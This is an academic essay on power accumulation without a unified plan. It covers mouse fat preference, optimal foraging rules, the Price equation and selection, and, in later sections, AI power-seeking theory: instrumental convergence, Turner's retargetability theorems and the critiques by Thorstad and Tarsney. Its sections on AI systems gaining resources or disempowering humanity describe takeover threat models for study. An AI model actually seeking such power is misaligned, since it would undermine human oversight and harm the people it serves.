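# Organisms and organizations that accumulate power without a unified plan

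## What it means to gain power without a plan

Animals, tumours, government bureaus and empires can all gain food, territory, money or control over others even though no part of them planned the whole gain. Their parts follow simple rules or chase nearby rewards, and the effects add up. An observer who sees only the total may think a single purpose produced it. Biologists, political scientists and historians have mostly studied such cases separately. Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers now ask whether trained AI systems could accumulate power in the same way.

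The appetite for sugar and fat shows the pattern on a small scale. In *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2022) gave mice one bottle of artificial sweetener and one of a fat emulsion, and counted the licks at each. The mice preferred the sweetener at first, but their preference shifted within a day, and by 48 hours they drank almost only the fat. The change depends on a signal from the intestine, where fat excites fibres of the vagus nerve, which excite a small region of the brainstem. When the researchers silenced the brainstem cells that respond to fat, the mice still chose fat over water at first taste, but they never formed the lasting preference. Calories as such do not drive the preference, because mice also switched to fat when the other bottle held sugar of equal energy. The mouse ends up with a rich supply of food because the circuit responds to certain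 molecules in the gut. As far as these experiments show, nothing in the circuit measures how much energy the mouse has gained or what the energy is for.

People have similar appetites from birth. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* (2025) reviews research showing that newborns respond to sweet tastes with pleased expressions and sucking. *Honey, Hadza, hunter-gatherers, and human evolution* (Marlowe, Berbesque and colleagues, 2014) reports that among the Hadza, a foraging people of Tanzania, men and women both rank honey as their favourite food, and men climb tall baobab trees to raid the hives of stinging bees. Honey is the most energy-dense food in nature, and *Oral health in transition* estimates that honey and bee larvae together supply about 11 to 15% of the calories in the Hadza bush diet. A man can climb for honey just because he wants it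 and still gain this energy.

### Power, heuristics and unified intent

Here, power means control over resources, territory, budgets, numbers or other agents that widens what an entity can do next. A forager who brings home honey gains power in a limited sense, because the honey provides energy for more foraging. Gains that don't widen what an entity can do are excluded, such as when someone eats chocolate until they are ill and can do less as a result. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar definition from AI research, a mathematical model by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which power is roughly an agent's ability to reach valuable states in the future. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks an agent's options at all. A bureau that accepts a narrower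 legal mandate in return for a larger budget may be an example. Claims that an entity has accumulated power are better supported when several measures rise together, as when an empire gains land, subjects and revenue.

A heuristic is a simple rule for acting on a few local cues without working out the long-run result. Rats, for example, will eat an unfamiliar food if they have smelled it on another rat's mouth, but not if they have smelled it elsewhere on its body. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990) cite this case in *The Past Explains the Present* and add a hypothetical rule of attacking only smaller rivals. An animal that followed such a rule for a season might come to hold more ground than its neighbours without having any concept of territory.

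Unified intent is a single representation of the overall outcome that guides the parts towards it. A map of the whole empire that a historian draws after the conquests does not qualify, because it guided nobody. An order that moves ten regiments does not qualify either if the commander who gave it has no picture of where the frontier will finally lie.

These terms let us distinguish three situations that look alike from outside. In the first, no part represents any gain. A microbe whose chemistry mimics that of its host escapes the immune system and multiplies without representing hosts, immunity or numbers. In the second, the parts seek local gains but none seeks the total. One official wants more staff, another wants a quiet border, and the state that employs them grows. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, compare a social system to an ecosystem or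 an economy, whose shape comes from feedback among its components, and deny that it resembles a mind. They add that any explanation of the whole must therefore start from what is in the individuals' heads. In the third, somebody pictured the overall gain beforehand, and that plan directed the parts.

The size of a gain does little to tell these situations apart. The human population rose from about five million to five billion over ten thousand years, and Tooby and Cosmides attribute most or all of the rise to better food production, medicine and public health. Most human behaviour could therefore have contributed nothing to this thousandfold gain, and nobody aimed for that total.

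Better evidence comes from separating things that normally occur together. An experimenter can, for example, supply a cue without the resource it usually accompanies. Artificial sweetener activates the same tongue receptors as sugar but not the gut's sugar circuit, and mice form no lasting preference for it, as Li and colleagues note from earlier work. The tongue's rule and the gut's rule thus respond to different cues. For organizations, the most useful cases are those in which one part's gain harms the whole. A planner with enough authority would stop the part, whereas without a planner it continues until something else intervenes. This second test is weaker because a real planner may lack the authority, and many cases will be mixtures of the two.

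### Organisms as adaptation-executors

Biology has the most developed account of how behaviour can look purposeful without a matching purpose behind it. Inherited designs vary, and a variant that causes more copies of itself to exist becomes more common. Over many generations this process builds adaptations, which are mechanisms that spread because they solved a recurring problem for the animals that carried them. Tooby and Cosmides compare the process to an engineer without foresight. Selection built these mechanisms in the past, and they produce behaviour by responding to present cues. It does not adjust an individual animal's behaviour to its particular situation. Tooby and Cosmides therefore describe organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers", where fitness is roughly the number of descendants that a design leaves on average.

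Behaviour therefore fits past environments. An animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in. If its behaviour still raises its fitness, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways the mechanism depends on. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that explaining an adaptation by its present effects on reproduction is like explaining the sediments of the Grand Canyon by the direction of today's wind, which accounts for the top 0.02 millimetres of some 3,000 metres. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Symons (1990) gives the example of the human taste for sugar, which is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive now. In countries with abundant refined sugar it often is not, and *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) links it to obesity and diabetes.

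Not all biologists accepted this. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, held in 1987 that a biological explanation of widespread current behaviour must appeal to its present contribution to fitness. Robin Dunbar proposed in 1988 that varied social strategies express one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. A related objection is that the contrast between executing and maximizing confuses how an organism works with why it works that way. A chess program pursues a winning position by executing instructions, so the two descriptions are compatible. Likewise, according to this objection, an organism maximizes its expected fitness by executing its adaptations, and its behaviour fails in a new environment only because its built-in expectations are out of date.

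Tooby and Cosmides argue that their critics are the ones who are confused. Selection is a feedback process, which looks like goal-seeking, so people mistake a "goal" of evolution for a goal inside the animal. An explanation of how a trait evolved can be entirely right even if the animal has no representation of fitness. The chess comparison also undermines the critics' case, because a chess program contains an explicit score for positions and uses it to choose moves. Symons borrows an analogy from Paul Turke, one of the opponents in the debate, that an organism whose basic rule was to maximize offspring would be like a chess program whose only rule was "win", which specifies a result but gives no way to choose a move.

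A decision rule needs cues that predict outcomes, and what a cue predicts depends on the environment. Children who grow up together are likely to be siblings in a foraging band, but not in a kibbutz nursery. A rule meant to succeed in every possible environment therefore couldn't rely on any cue, and would choose at random. An animal also can't observe its eventual descendants when it acts, so it has to rely on proxies for fitness, such as sweetness or warmth.

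This argument rules out a mechanism that maximizes fitness in all possible environments, but Turke proposed only that human consciousness is general enough to keep modern behaviour close to fitness-maximizing. The evidence on family size counts for more against that weaker claim. Prosperous people in industrial countries have far fewer children than they could support, often by deliberate choice, while North American Hutterites average more than ten and hardly anyone imitates them. Tooby and Cosmides go too far when they call a goal like "maximize your fitness" probably impossible to build into any computational system, since a reader of Darwin could adopt that goal, even if they pursued it badly. The narrower claim that no known evolved mechanism has fitness as its goal still stands. A defender of "expected fitness" can explain every failure by blaming outdated expectations, but then all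 the predictions come from the inherited expectations, which are the adaptations under another name.

An organism can lack a unified plan and still think. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some mechanisms seek goals, though only immediate ones such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant". They also count planning as an evolved capacity, and Symons describes people as active assessors and planners. The members of a human organization can therefore each have a plan even when the organization as a whole has none.

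### Why the question arose for AI

The usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power starts with an agent that plans and rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because these means are useful for a wide range of goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that such means are useful from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would serve most of a person's goals, yet few people would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. The claim that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity is stronger still, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to establish it. He also notes that many arguments from usefulness to pursuit assume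 that artificial agents have goals and optimize them, which may not be obvious.

A trained system need not fit that assumption. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's internal parameters according to reward, but *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that this does not make reward the system's goal, much as selection for fitness does not make fitness an organism's goal. The paper expects highly capable AI to plan, but it also considers a system that cannot plan and relies on context-sensitive heuristics instead. Training would keep those heuristics because they are useful, and since power is so often useful, they "may be sufficient for excessive power seeking". This conjecture about what selection would favour has no experimental support.

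*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) lists organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as patterns that expand their own influence and can come to dominate a large system unless competition or suppression prevents it. The essay does not examine these precedents, and the AI systems Christiano fears understand the world in detail, so they are closer to planners than to a circuit in a mouse's gut. Whether the precedents apply to systems with less foresight is a separate question.

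### Four questions for every case

Four questions can be used to compare things as outwardly different as a weed and a ministry. The appetite for fat can serve as a test case.

1. *What is the local rule?* The answer should name the cue and the action, and should make no mention of the total. For the mouse it is something like "return to the source that produced this signal in the gut".

2. *How do local effects add up?* Some gains merely sum, while others compound because each one makes the next easier. A meal adds a little stored energy. Compounding begins when that energy goes into offspring that inherit the same appetite.

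3. *What copies or removes the rules?* This is a question about differential selection, a process in which some variants are copied or kept more than others because of what they do. For appetites the copying runs through genes and takes many generations. An organization can copy a procedure in an afternoon.

4. *What holds growth back?* A check is anything that limits a rule's growth, such as a predator, an immune system, a budget or a superior's veto. Some checks on appetite lie inside the body: the gut hormone CCK, which carries the signal behind the preference for sugar, is better known for suppressing hunger. Others lay outside it, in the height of the baobab and the stings of the bees. Cheap sugar removed the outside checks too recently for selection to have changed the appetite much in response.

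## Mathematical models of foraging: how simple rules come close to the best possible intake

An appetite moves an animal towards food, but it does not determine how long the animal should search one place before trying another. Food often lies in patches, such as bushes with berries, and each patch yields less as the forager empties it. A forager spends much of its time travelling if it leaves too early and searching for scraps if it leaves too late. A planner who knew the whole habitat could work out the best time to leave. Ecologists have calculated how much food such a planner would get, so they can measure what share of it a forager would get by following a crude rule.

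### The marginal value theorem

The ecologist Eric Charnov published the standard solution in 1976. According to his marginal value theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to its average rate for the habitat, counting the time it spends travelling. The derivation takes a few lines. Let g(t) be the food that the forager has gained after a time t in a patch, and let T be the travel time from one patch to the next. If all patches are alike, the long-run rate of intake is

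R(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

This rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires g′(t)(T + t) = g(t), or

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t).

Here g′(t) is the current rate of gain, and g(t)/(T + t) is the average rate. *A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) gives a geometric version, in which a straight line starts T seconds before the forager arrives and just touches the gain curve. The point of contact marks the time to leave, and the slope of the line is the best possible rate.

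Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, lists the predictions of the marginal value theorem. Foragers should stay longer in a patch when travel takes longer or the habitat is poorer. Where patches differ, they should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the same level, and so take more from the better ones.

For a worked example, suppose that the gain curve is g(t) = At/(t + h), where A is all the food in the patch and h is the time it takes to find half of it. Dividing by T + t and rearranging gives

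R(t) = A / (t + h + T + hT/t).

The forager cannot change h or T, so it does best by making t + hT/t as small as possible. The derivative of that sum is 1 − hT/t², which is zero when t = √(hT). With 100 units of food, h = 10 seconds and T = 40 seconds, the best stay is √400 = 20 seconds. The table compares this stay with others, then shows the effect of reducing the travel time to 2.5 seconds.

| Travel time | Stay in patch | Food per visit | Food per second | Share of best rate |
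|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 15 s | 60.0 | 1.09 | 98% |
| 40 s | 20 s | 66.7 | 1.11 | 100% |
| 40 s | 30 s | 75.0 | 1.07 | 96% |
| 2.5 s | 5 s | 33.3 | 4.44 | 100% |
| 2.5 s | 20 s | 66.7 | 2.96 | 67% |

A forager that always leaves after 15 seconds loses under 2% of the best rate, and one that always stays for 30 seconds loses under 4%. These errors reduce intake only slightly because, at the best moment to leave, the patch still yields exactly the average rate, so an extra second there yields about as much as a second spent elsewhere does on average. With this gain curve, a forager that stays half or twice as long as it should loses at most a ninth of the best rate, whatever the values of h and T.

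Larger errors reduce intake much more. When the travel time falls from 40 seconds to 2.5, the best stay falls from 20 seconds to 5, and a forager that keeps to its old 20-second rule gets only two thirds of the intake it could. Its intake still nearly triples, from 1.11 to 2.96 units per second, because the habitat has become easier to exploit. Someone who measured only intake might therefore conclude that the rule suited the new conditions.

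### Rules of thumb for leaving a patch

Green (2004), in *A simpler, more general method of finding the optimal foraging strategy*, objects that Charnov's theorem gives the time to leave but no way for an animal to tell when that time has come. The theorem assumes that food arrives continuously, but a bird hunting for grubs finds nothing for a while and then a whole grub. Its current rate of gain is zero at almost every moment, so it needs a cue it can observe to decide when to leave.

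Ecologists have concentrated on three simple rules for when to leave a patch of food. A forager using a fixed-time rule leaves after a set period, however much it has caught. One using a fixed-number rule leaves after catching a set number of prey, however long that takes. One using a giving-up-time rule leaves once a set interval has passed without a catch.

The best of the three rules depends on how prey are distributed among the patches. Green's 1989 report describes a comparison by Iwasa, Higashi and Yamamura, who assumed that the forager searches each patch at random. If all patches start with the same number of prey, the fixed-number rule is best, because each catch means that one fewer remains. If prey have scattered independently, so that their numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the fixed-time rule is best, because the forager cannot tell from the number it has caught how many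 are left. If prey are strongly clumped, with many poor patches and a few rich ones, the giving-up-time rule is best, because a catch suggests that more are nearby. It is still not the best possible rule, since a forager that follows it ignores everything before its last catch.

A rule that suits one distribution of food can do badly in another. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* (2024) explains that where patches vary greatly, a forager with a fixed-number rule stays too long in poor patches because it has to find its set number of items before leaving, and one with a fixed-time rule stays for its full period even if it finds almost nothing.

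Some simple rules are nearly as good as the optimum. Green (1990), in *Can Optimal Foraging Stabilize a Predator-Prey System?*, modelled a predator in a habitat where prey were strongly clumped and patches held five on average. Searching a whole patch took one unit of time, and travelling between patches took a tenth of a unit. Green computed the best strategy, which yielded 8.074 prey per unit of time, and compared it with a simple rule. Under this rule, the predator starts each patch with enough time to search about 7.5% of it, each catch adds enough time to search another 13%, and the predator leaves when the time runs out. The rule yielded 8.071 prey per unit of time, less than 0.05% below the best. A predator that searched every patch completely caught prey at only 56% of the best rate.

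The wind-up rule also tolerates some change. When Green applied the best rule for one habitat to another where patches held twice or half as many prey, it still achieved about 90% of the best rate. This change was much milder than the sixteenfold cut in travel time in the worked example.

In *Imperfectly optimal animals*, Janetos and Cole (1981) compared simple foraging rules with the optimal strategy and found that the simple rules always did worse, but sometimes only slightly. The size of the gap depends on which information a rule leaves out. In a case Green worked out in 1989, half the patches were twice as large as the others. A forager that treated large and small patches alike fell about 1% short of the best possible intake rate, while one that ignored what it had caught so far fell 43% short.

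In Green's 1990 model, the gains from foraging also compound through offspring. Predators die at a constant rate and multiply in proportion to what they catch. As their numbers grow, they reduce the prey, and the shortage then limits the predators. Near the point where the two populations balance, it made little difference whether the predators kept to one fixed rule or always switched to the best one. A crude rule could therefore support about the same population as perfect foraging. Whether the balance was stable depended on other things, such as how long a predator took to handle each catch.

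### Evidence-accumulation models

Neuroscientists often model a decision as a quantity that builds up from noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and triggers an action. Davidson and El Hady (2019), in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*, used this idea to model how an animal might decide to leave a patch. Their decision variable x starts at zero on arrival and changes according to

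τ dx = (α − r(t)) dt + σ dW(t).

Here r(t) is the rate at which food arrives, α is a constant drift, σ dW(t) is random noise, and τ sets how fast x changes. The animal leaves when x reaches the threshold. A running average of the animal's past intake adjusts the threshold, so the animal leaves sooner in a habitat where it has been eating well.

Different values of the drift produce different rules of thumb. If the drift is positive, x rises towards the threshold while the animal finds nothing, and each piece of food pushes it back, as a catch rewinds Green's toy. If the drift is zero and the threshold is negative, only food moves x towards the threshold, so the animal leaves after finding a fixed amount. Suitable versions of both rules make exactly the decisions that Charnov's theorem requires when food arrives smoothly, there is no noise, and the running average is accurate.

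The two rules perform differently in more complicated habitats. Davidson and El Hady simulated a habitat where the density of food varied from patch to patch. Foragers with positive drift stayed longer in the richer patches and earned close to the best rate, while foragers that counted food left rich patches early and lingered in poor ones. The counting foragers did better in another habitat, where every patch held the same amount of food in a few large pieces. They even exceeded the theorem's maximum rate, because they tended to leave just after finding food, whereas the theorem assumes that food arrives continuously.

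A forager can use a running average of its past intake to adjust to changed conditions without a plan. Suppose the forager from the worked example, whose travel time has fallen to 2.5 seconds, now leaves a patch whenever its current rate of gain drops to its own past average. Its old 20-second stays have raised that average to 2.96 units per second. Leaving at that rate shortens its stay to 8.4 seconds and brings its intake to 94% of the maximum. Once its average has caught up, the next adjustment shortens the stay to 5.4 seconds and brings the intake to 99.8%. The forager never represents the travel time or the shape of the gain curve. It must still sense its current rate of gain, which is hard when food comes in pieces, and Davidson and El Hady's model forager also has to know how large and how rich patches usually are.

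An animal that cannot tell how good a patch is cannot follow Charnov's theorem exactly, even if it reasons perfectly. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2021), in *Uncertainty drives deviations in normative foraging decision strategies*, modelled an ideal forager that updates its beliefs correctly after every find. Compared with the theorem, it stayed too long in poor patches and not long enough in rich ones. When some patches were empty and the rest were alike, its best strategy was a simple combination of a giving-up time and a count. It waited a set time for a first find, left if none came, and otherwise ate until the patch had thinned to a set level.

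Real animals most often stay longer in patches than the theorem predicts. Davidson and El Hady reproduced this in their model by making extra food worth less to an animal that is already eating well. If animals do work this way, their intake is limited partly from within, and they would eat less than the maximum when food is plentiful. But the modellers added this feature to reproduce the long stays, so the match is only weak evidence for it. Kilpatrick and colleagues' model, which includes uncertainty, can explain long stays in poor patches without this feature.

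### Planning and unfamiliar settings

A recent experiment with artificial agents suggests that planning helps with foraging. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) placed agents in a simulated world with two patches, whose rewards shrank the longer an agent stayed. The distance between the patches varied by episode. Two of the learning algorithms worked by trial and error alone. The third also learned a world model, a compact representation that predicts the results of actions, and used it to simulate 15 steps ahead. Agents with the world model learned to leave patches at about the time Charnov's theorem prescribes, which the researchers attribute to anticipation rather than reward maximization alone. The algorithms differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the world model.

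The result also leaves open whether a forager with a good rule needs to predict anything. Green's toy makes no predictions, and its intake rate is less than 0.05% below the best possible. In a stable habitat, then, a forager can come close to the best intake without planning. The toy's spring does need suitable settings, which Green computed from a known distribution of prey. An animal would have to get its settings from natural selection or learning. The agents in the 2025 experiment had to discover for themselves when to leave, and a world model may help most with that kind of search.

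*Suboptimal foraging theory* (Railsback, 2022) describes a model in which animals choose each day among five patches with different chances of finding food and of surviving predators. The animals use a deliberately simple forecast. Each assumes that conditions will not change and that it will stay in one patch until the tenth day, but it chooses again every morning. Their choices and survival came very close to the optimum. When Railsback let each catch reduce the food left for others, there was no longer a clear optimum, because each animal's best choice depended on what all the others did. He adds that behaviour produced by machine learning solves the problem it was trained on, but modellers cannot safely assume it will work under other conditions.

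Rands (2011), in *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb*, studied a pair of foragers, the smallest possible group. He compared the optimal solution of their game with a simulation in which both followed a simple rule. The simulation partly matched the optimal solution, and differed most from it when the partners gained or lost energy differently. A rule that works for a lone forager, or for a pair of identical ones, may therefore work poorly in a group whose members differ.

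Pierce and Ollason (1987) rejected the whole approach in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*. They argued that nobody should expect animals to be optimal, and that optimization theory is the wrong tool for studying what evolution has produced. Their objection is serious for anyone who infers from the models that selection has perfected foraging. It doesn't affect the calculation that a simple rule would achieve nearly the best intake rate in a given habitat, because that calculation holds whether or not any animal uses the rule.

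Davidson and El Hady's rules lead to identical decisions in a predictable habitat, so a match between an animal's behaviour and the optimum does not show which rule it uses. An experimenter can tell the rules apart by varying the density of food between patches without marking which are rich. An animal that treats each find as a reason to stay should then spend longer in the rich patches, while one that counts its finds should leave them sooner.

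## Mathematical models of why acquisitive rules become common

Simple foraging rules work well only with suitable settings, which no animal calculates. A rule that made a predator abandon every patch immediately would be as simple as Green's, but the predator would starve. There are two formal explanations for why rules that gain food, territory or numbers are common among creatures that cannot foresee the total. The first is that such rules leave more copies of themselves than their rivals do. The second is that, of the many settings a decision rule could have, more lead towards power than away from it.

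### The Price equation

The first answer relies on differential selection. George Price, a chemist who had turned to evolutionary theory, published the most general description of selection in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z measures some trait in each member of a population, such as how readily it takes food from others. Δz̄ is the change in the average of z from one generation to the next. A member's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average number, so the average of w is one.

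Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and the trait, measures selection. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the two are unrelated. The last term measures transmission. In it, Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents. This term is negative if, for example, offspring often fail to pick up a parent's rule.

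Each parent counts towards the next generation in proportion to its number of offspring, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Because w averages one, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance of w and z.

The Price equation is derived only from definitions, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Some critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information, and that the equation is valuable because it defines selection. Price himself became disappointed with it. In a 1973 letter described in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he complained that it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population.

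### A small advantage over many generations

Suppose that 1% of a population follows an acquisitive rule and everyone else follows a rival rule. Each follower of the acquisitive rule leaves 1.1 copies for every 1.0 that a rival leaves. Let z be 1 for followers and 0 for rivals, so that its average is the followers' share, p. If all copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero and the share changes each generation by

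Cov(w, z) = 0.1 p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.1p).

In the first generation, the share following the rule rises by about a tenth of a percentage point, from 1% to 1.1%. By the time half the population follows the rule, the share is rising by 2.4 points per generation. The advantage is 10% throughout, but selection changes the share slowly while nearly everyone follows the same rule, because there is little variation. The rate of increase therefore depends on both the selection pressure and the makeup of the population, a mixture that Price complained about.

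The ratio of followers to rivals is easier to track, because it grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the two groups are equal when 1.1ᵗ = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations.

| Generation | Share following the acquisitive rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

Imperfect copying can stop this spread. If one copy in twenty reverts to the rival rule, the acquisitive rule levels off at 45% of the population. If one in ten reverts, it dies out, because 1.1 × 0.9 is less than one.

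Without copying, the advantage does not make the acquisitive rule more common. If followers still gather 10% more food but everyone leaves the same number of offspring, the covariance is zero and the rule's share is still 1% after 48 generations. The share also stays at 1% if followers leave more offspring but every newcomer picks a rule at random, with a 1% chance of picking the acquisitive one. In that case, selection adds a tenth of a percentage point to the share each generation, and transmission removes the same amount.

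A population can also change by retaining some variants longer than others. Retention alone can make a rule common, but it cannot increase the number of followers. For example, a population might start with 100 followers of an acquisitive rule and 9,900 rivals, none of whom reproduce. In each round all the followers survive, but one rival in eleven disappears. After 48 rounds about 102 rivals are left, so the 100 followers make up about half the population.

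The equation has no term for power, so an acquisitive rule spreads only if acquiring things leads to more copies of the rule. This doesn't always happen, since some prosperous people, for example, choose to have few children.

The Price equation also has no term for genes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* says it applies to any mode of transmission, including learning and culture, and *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* lists versions for changes in the brain and for learning from reward. The second paper also warns that the equation's structural assumptions limit its scope. In Gardner's derivation, for instance, each offspring has exactly one parent. This is true of a cell in a tumour, but not of an office that combines procedures from five other offices, unless someone decides how to divide the credit among them. Selection during AI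 training raises a similar question about what counts as a copy.

### Growth without selection

Totals can also grow without any competition between rules, most simply by addition. A bureau with 100 staff that hires ten more every year has 580 after 48 years, and each year's hiring does not depend on the previous year's.

Feedback from past gains can also make a growth curve steepen. If the bureau's size helps it win new posts and it grows by 10% a year, it has about 9,700 staff after 48 years. The ratio of followers to rivals in the selection example also grew by 10% at each step, so the arithmetic is the same. A steepening curve is therefore poor evidence of selection, since a single organization with an unchanging rule can produce one.

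A third route to accumulation is incomplete reversal, in which each increase is only partly undone. A bureau of 100 staff that adds ten in every crisis and sheds eight afterwards has 196 after 48 crises. Some economists and historians attribute the growth of government to this kind of ratchet effect.

Feedback can also amplify chance differences until they look like selection. In Pólya's urn, someone draws a ball at random from an urn that holds one red ball and one blue, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Neither colour starts with an advantage, but each draw makes the drawn colour more likely to be drawn again. In the long run every final mixture is equally likely, so in one run out of five a single colour ends up with at least nine tenths of the balls. An observer who saw only that run might look for a quality that made the colour successful. Gardner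 avoids this error by defining fitness as the number of copies a variant would leave on average across all possible chance outcomes. By that measure the two colours are equally fit at the start, and there is no selection between them.

Interventions can distinguish these routes. Removing half of a bureau's staff would halve its next gain if growth came from feedback, but leave that gain unchanged if growth came from simple addition. Testing for selection requires comparing variants to see whether others more often copy or keep those with the acquisitive rule. In real cases the routes often combine, as when an animal's extra food becomes extra offspring.

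### Counting the possible settings

The second mathematical explanation does not depend on copying. Alexander Turner and colleagues first proved that agents who choose optimally will keep their options open for most of the goals they could have. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to many decision rules that are far from optimal.

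They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. Going left leads to one outcome, in which a ghost kills the character, while going right leads to two, in which it survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the character's settings are the values it attaches to these three outcomes, and the values are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows what three kinds of chooser do under each of the six possible orders. The third is a satisficer, which accepts anything good enough and here picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3.

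| Value of death | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Chooser of the highest value | Chooser of the lowest value | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | 100% |

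An agent that chooses the highest value survives under four of the six orders, and so does one that chooses the lowest. For the satisficer, two orders favour survival and the other four are ties. The tendency to survive therefore doesn't come from choosing well.

The tendency to favour power comes from a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if any settings that make it favour the first set can be rearranged so that it favours the second. For example, suppose the settings are an order of preference over death, a cherry and an apple. Any order with death on top can be changed to put a fruit there by swapping death with either the cherry or the apple. No two of these swaps give the same order, so at least twice as many orders favour a fruit as favour death. In general, if there are n such rearrangements and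 no two give the same result, at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first. Survival keeps more outcomes within reach than death does, so most settings favour it, and the same holds for other forms of power that widen the range of possible outcomes.

Some rules are not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" rule that picks the same option whatever its settings. Many reflexes are like this, and the theorem does not apply to them.

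The result also depends on whether a rule attaches values to actions or to final outcomes. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose only one, climbing down a ladder, avoids death. If the rule attaches values to actions, at least four times as many settings favour a fatal action as favour the ladder. If it attaches values to final outcomes, most settings favour the ladder, because a living player can bring about far more outcomes than a dead one. A heuristic links a cue to an action, so the count based on final outcomes does not directly apply to it.

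That count may still describe the process that produced the heuristic. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of a training process and power-seeking as a property of what the process produces. To be retargetable, the process must search well enough to find the outcomes it could be directed toward. An early game-playing algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so none of the rewards Turner and Tadepalli considered could have directed it to a prize elsewhere. They speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable.

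### What a count leaves out

Counting the possible rankings of outcomes does not show how often each one occurs. Four of the six possible rankings favour survival, but if the two that put death first together occurred 95% of the time, an agent that chooses its top-ranked outcome would die that often.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, develops this objection by considering two ways to interpret the count. Counting rearrangements of an agent's values can't predict how that agent will behave, because it acts on the values it has. The count could measure how easily the agent might have turned out differently, but only if we assume that designers and training have little influence over the result. Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values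 would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements that favour a crime without making a crime more likely.

Thorstad also describes a modified problem in which a system that shuts down enters "Dreamland", a large network of states that it can never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most settings favour entering it. Accepting this conclusion means accepting that there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this reply gives up the reliance on the number of states that the original argument about shutdown needed.

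Showing that agents keep their options open also does not show that they take resources. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that their theorems do not establish this. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

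Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who treats the count as a forecast, but they do not refute the theorem or show that real processes favour harmless settings. His example of the old lady works because people learn morality from their upbringing. A simple heuristic learns no morality, so predicting what it will do requires examining the particular process that shaped it.

Christian Tarsney reaches a mixed conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which models an agent that maximizes expected value and has randomly generated goals. If one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger option extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Real options rarely compare this way, because most choices close off some possibilities while opening others.

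Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking exists uses a choice between two kinds of influence, in which the option that counts as more powerful depends on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless does better with the first option, which guarantees a perfect outcome, than with the second, which gives a five in six chance of one. An agent that values just one outcome does better with the second option, which gives it a chance of one half instead of one third.

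Tarsney's results are more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome, because such power would help achieve nearly any goal. They predict much less when many agents compete and none has a good chance of gaining that much power. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random.

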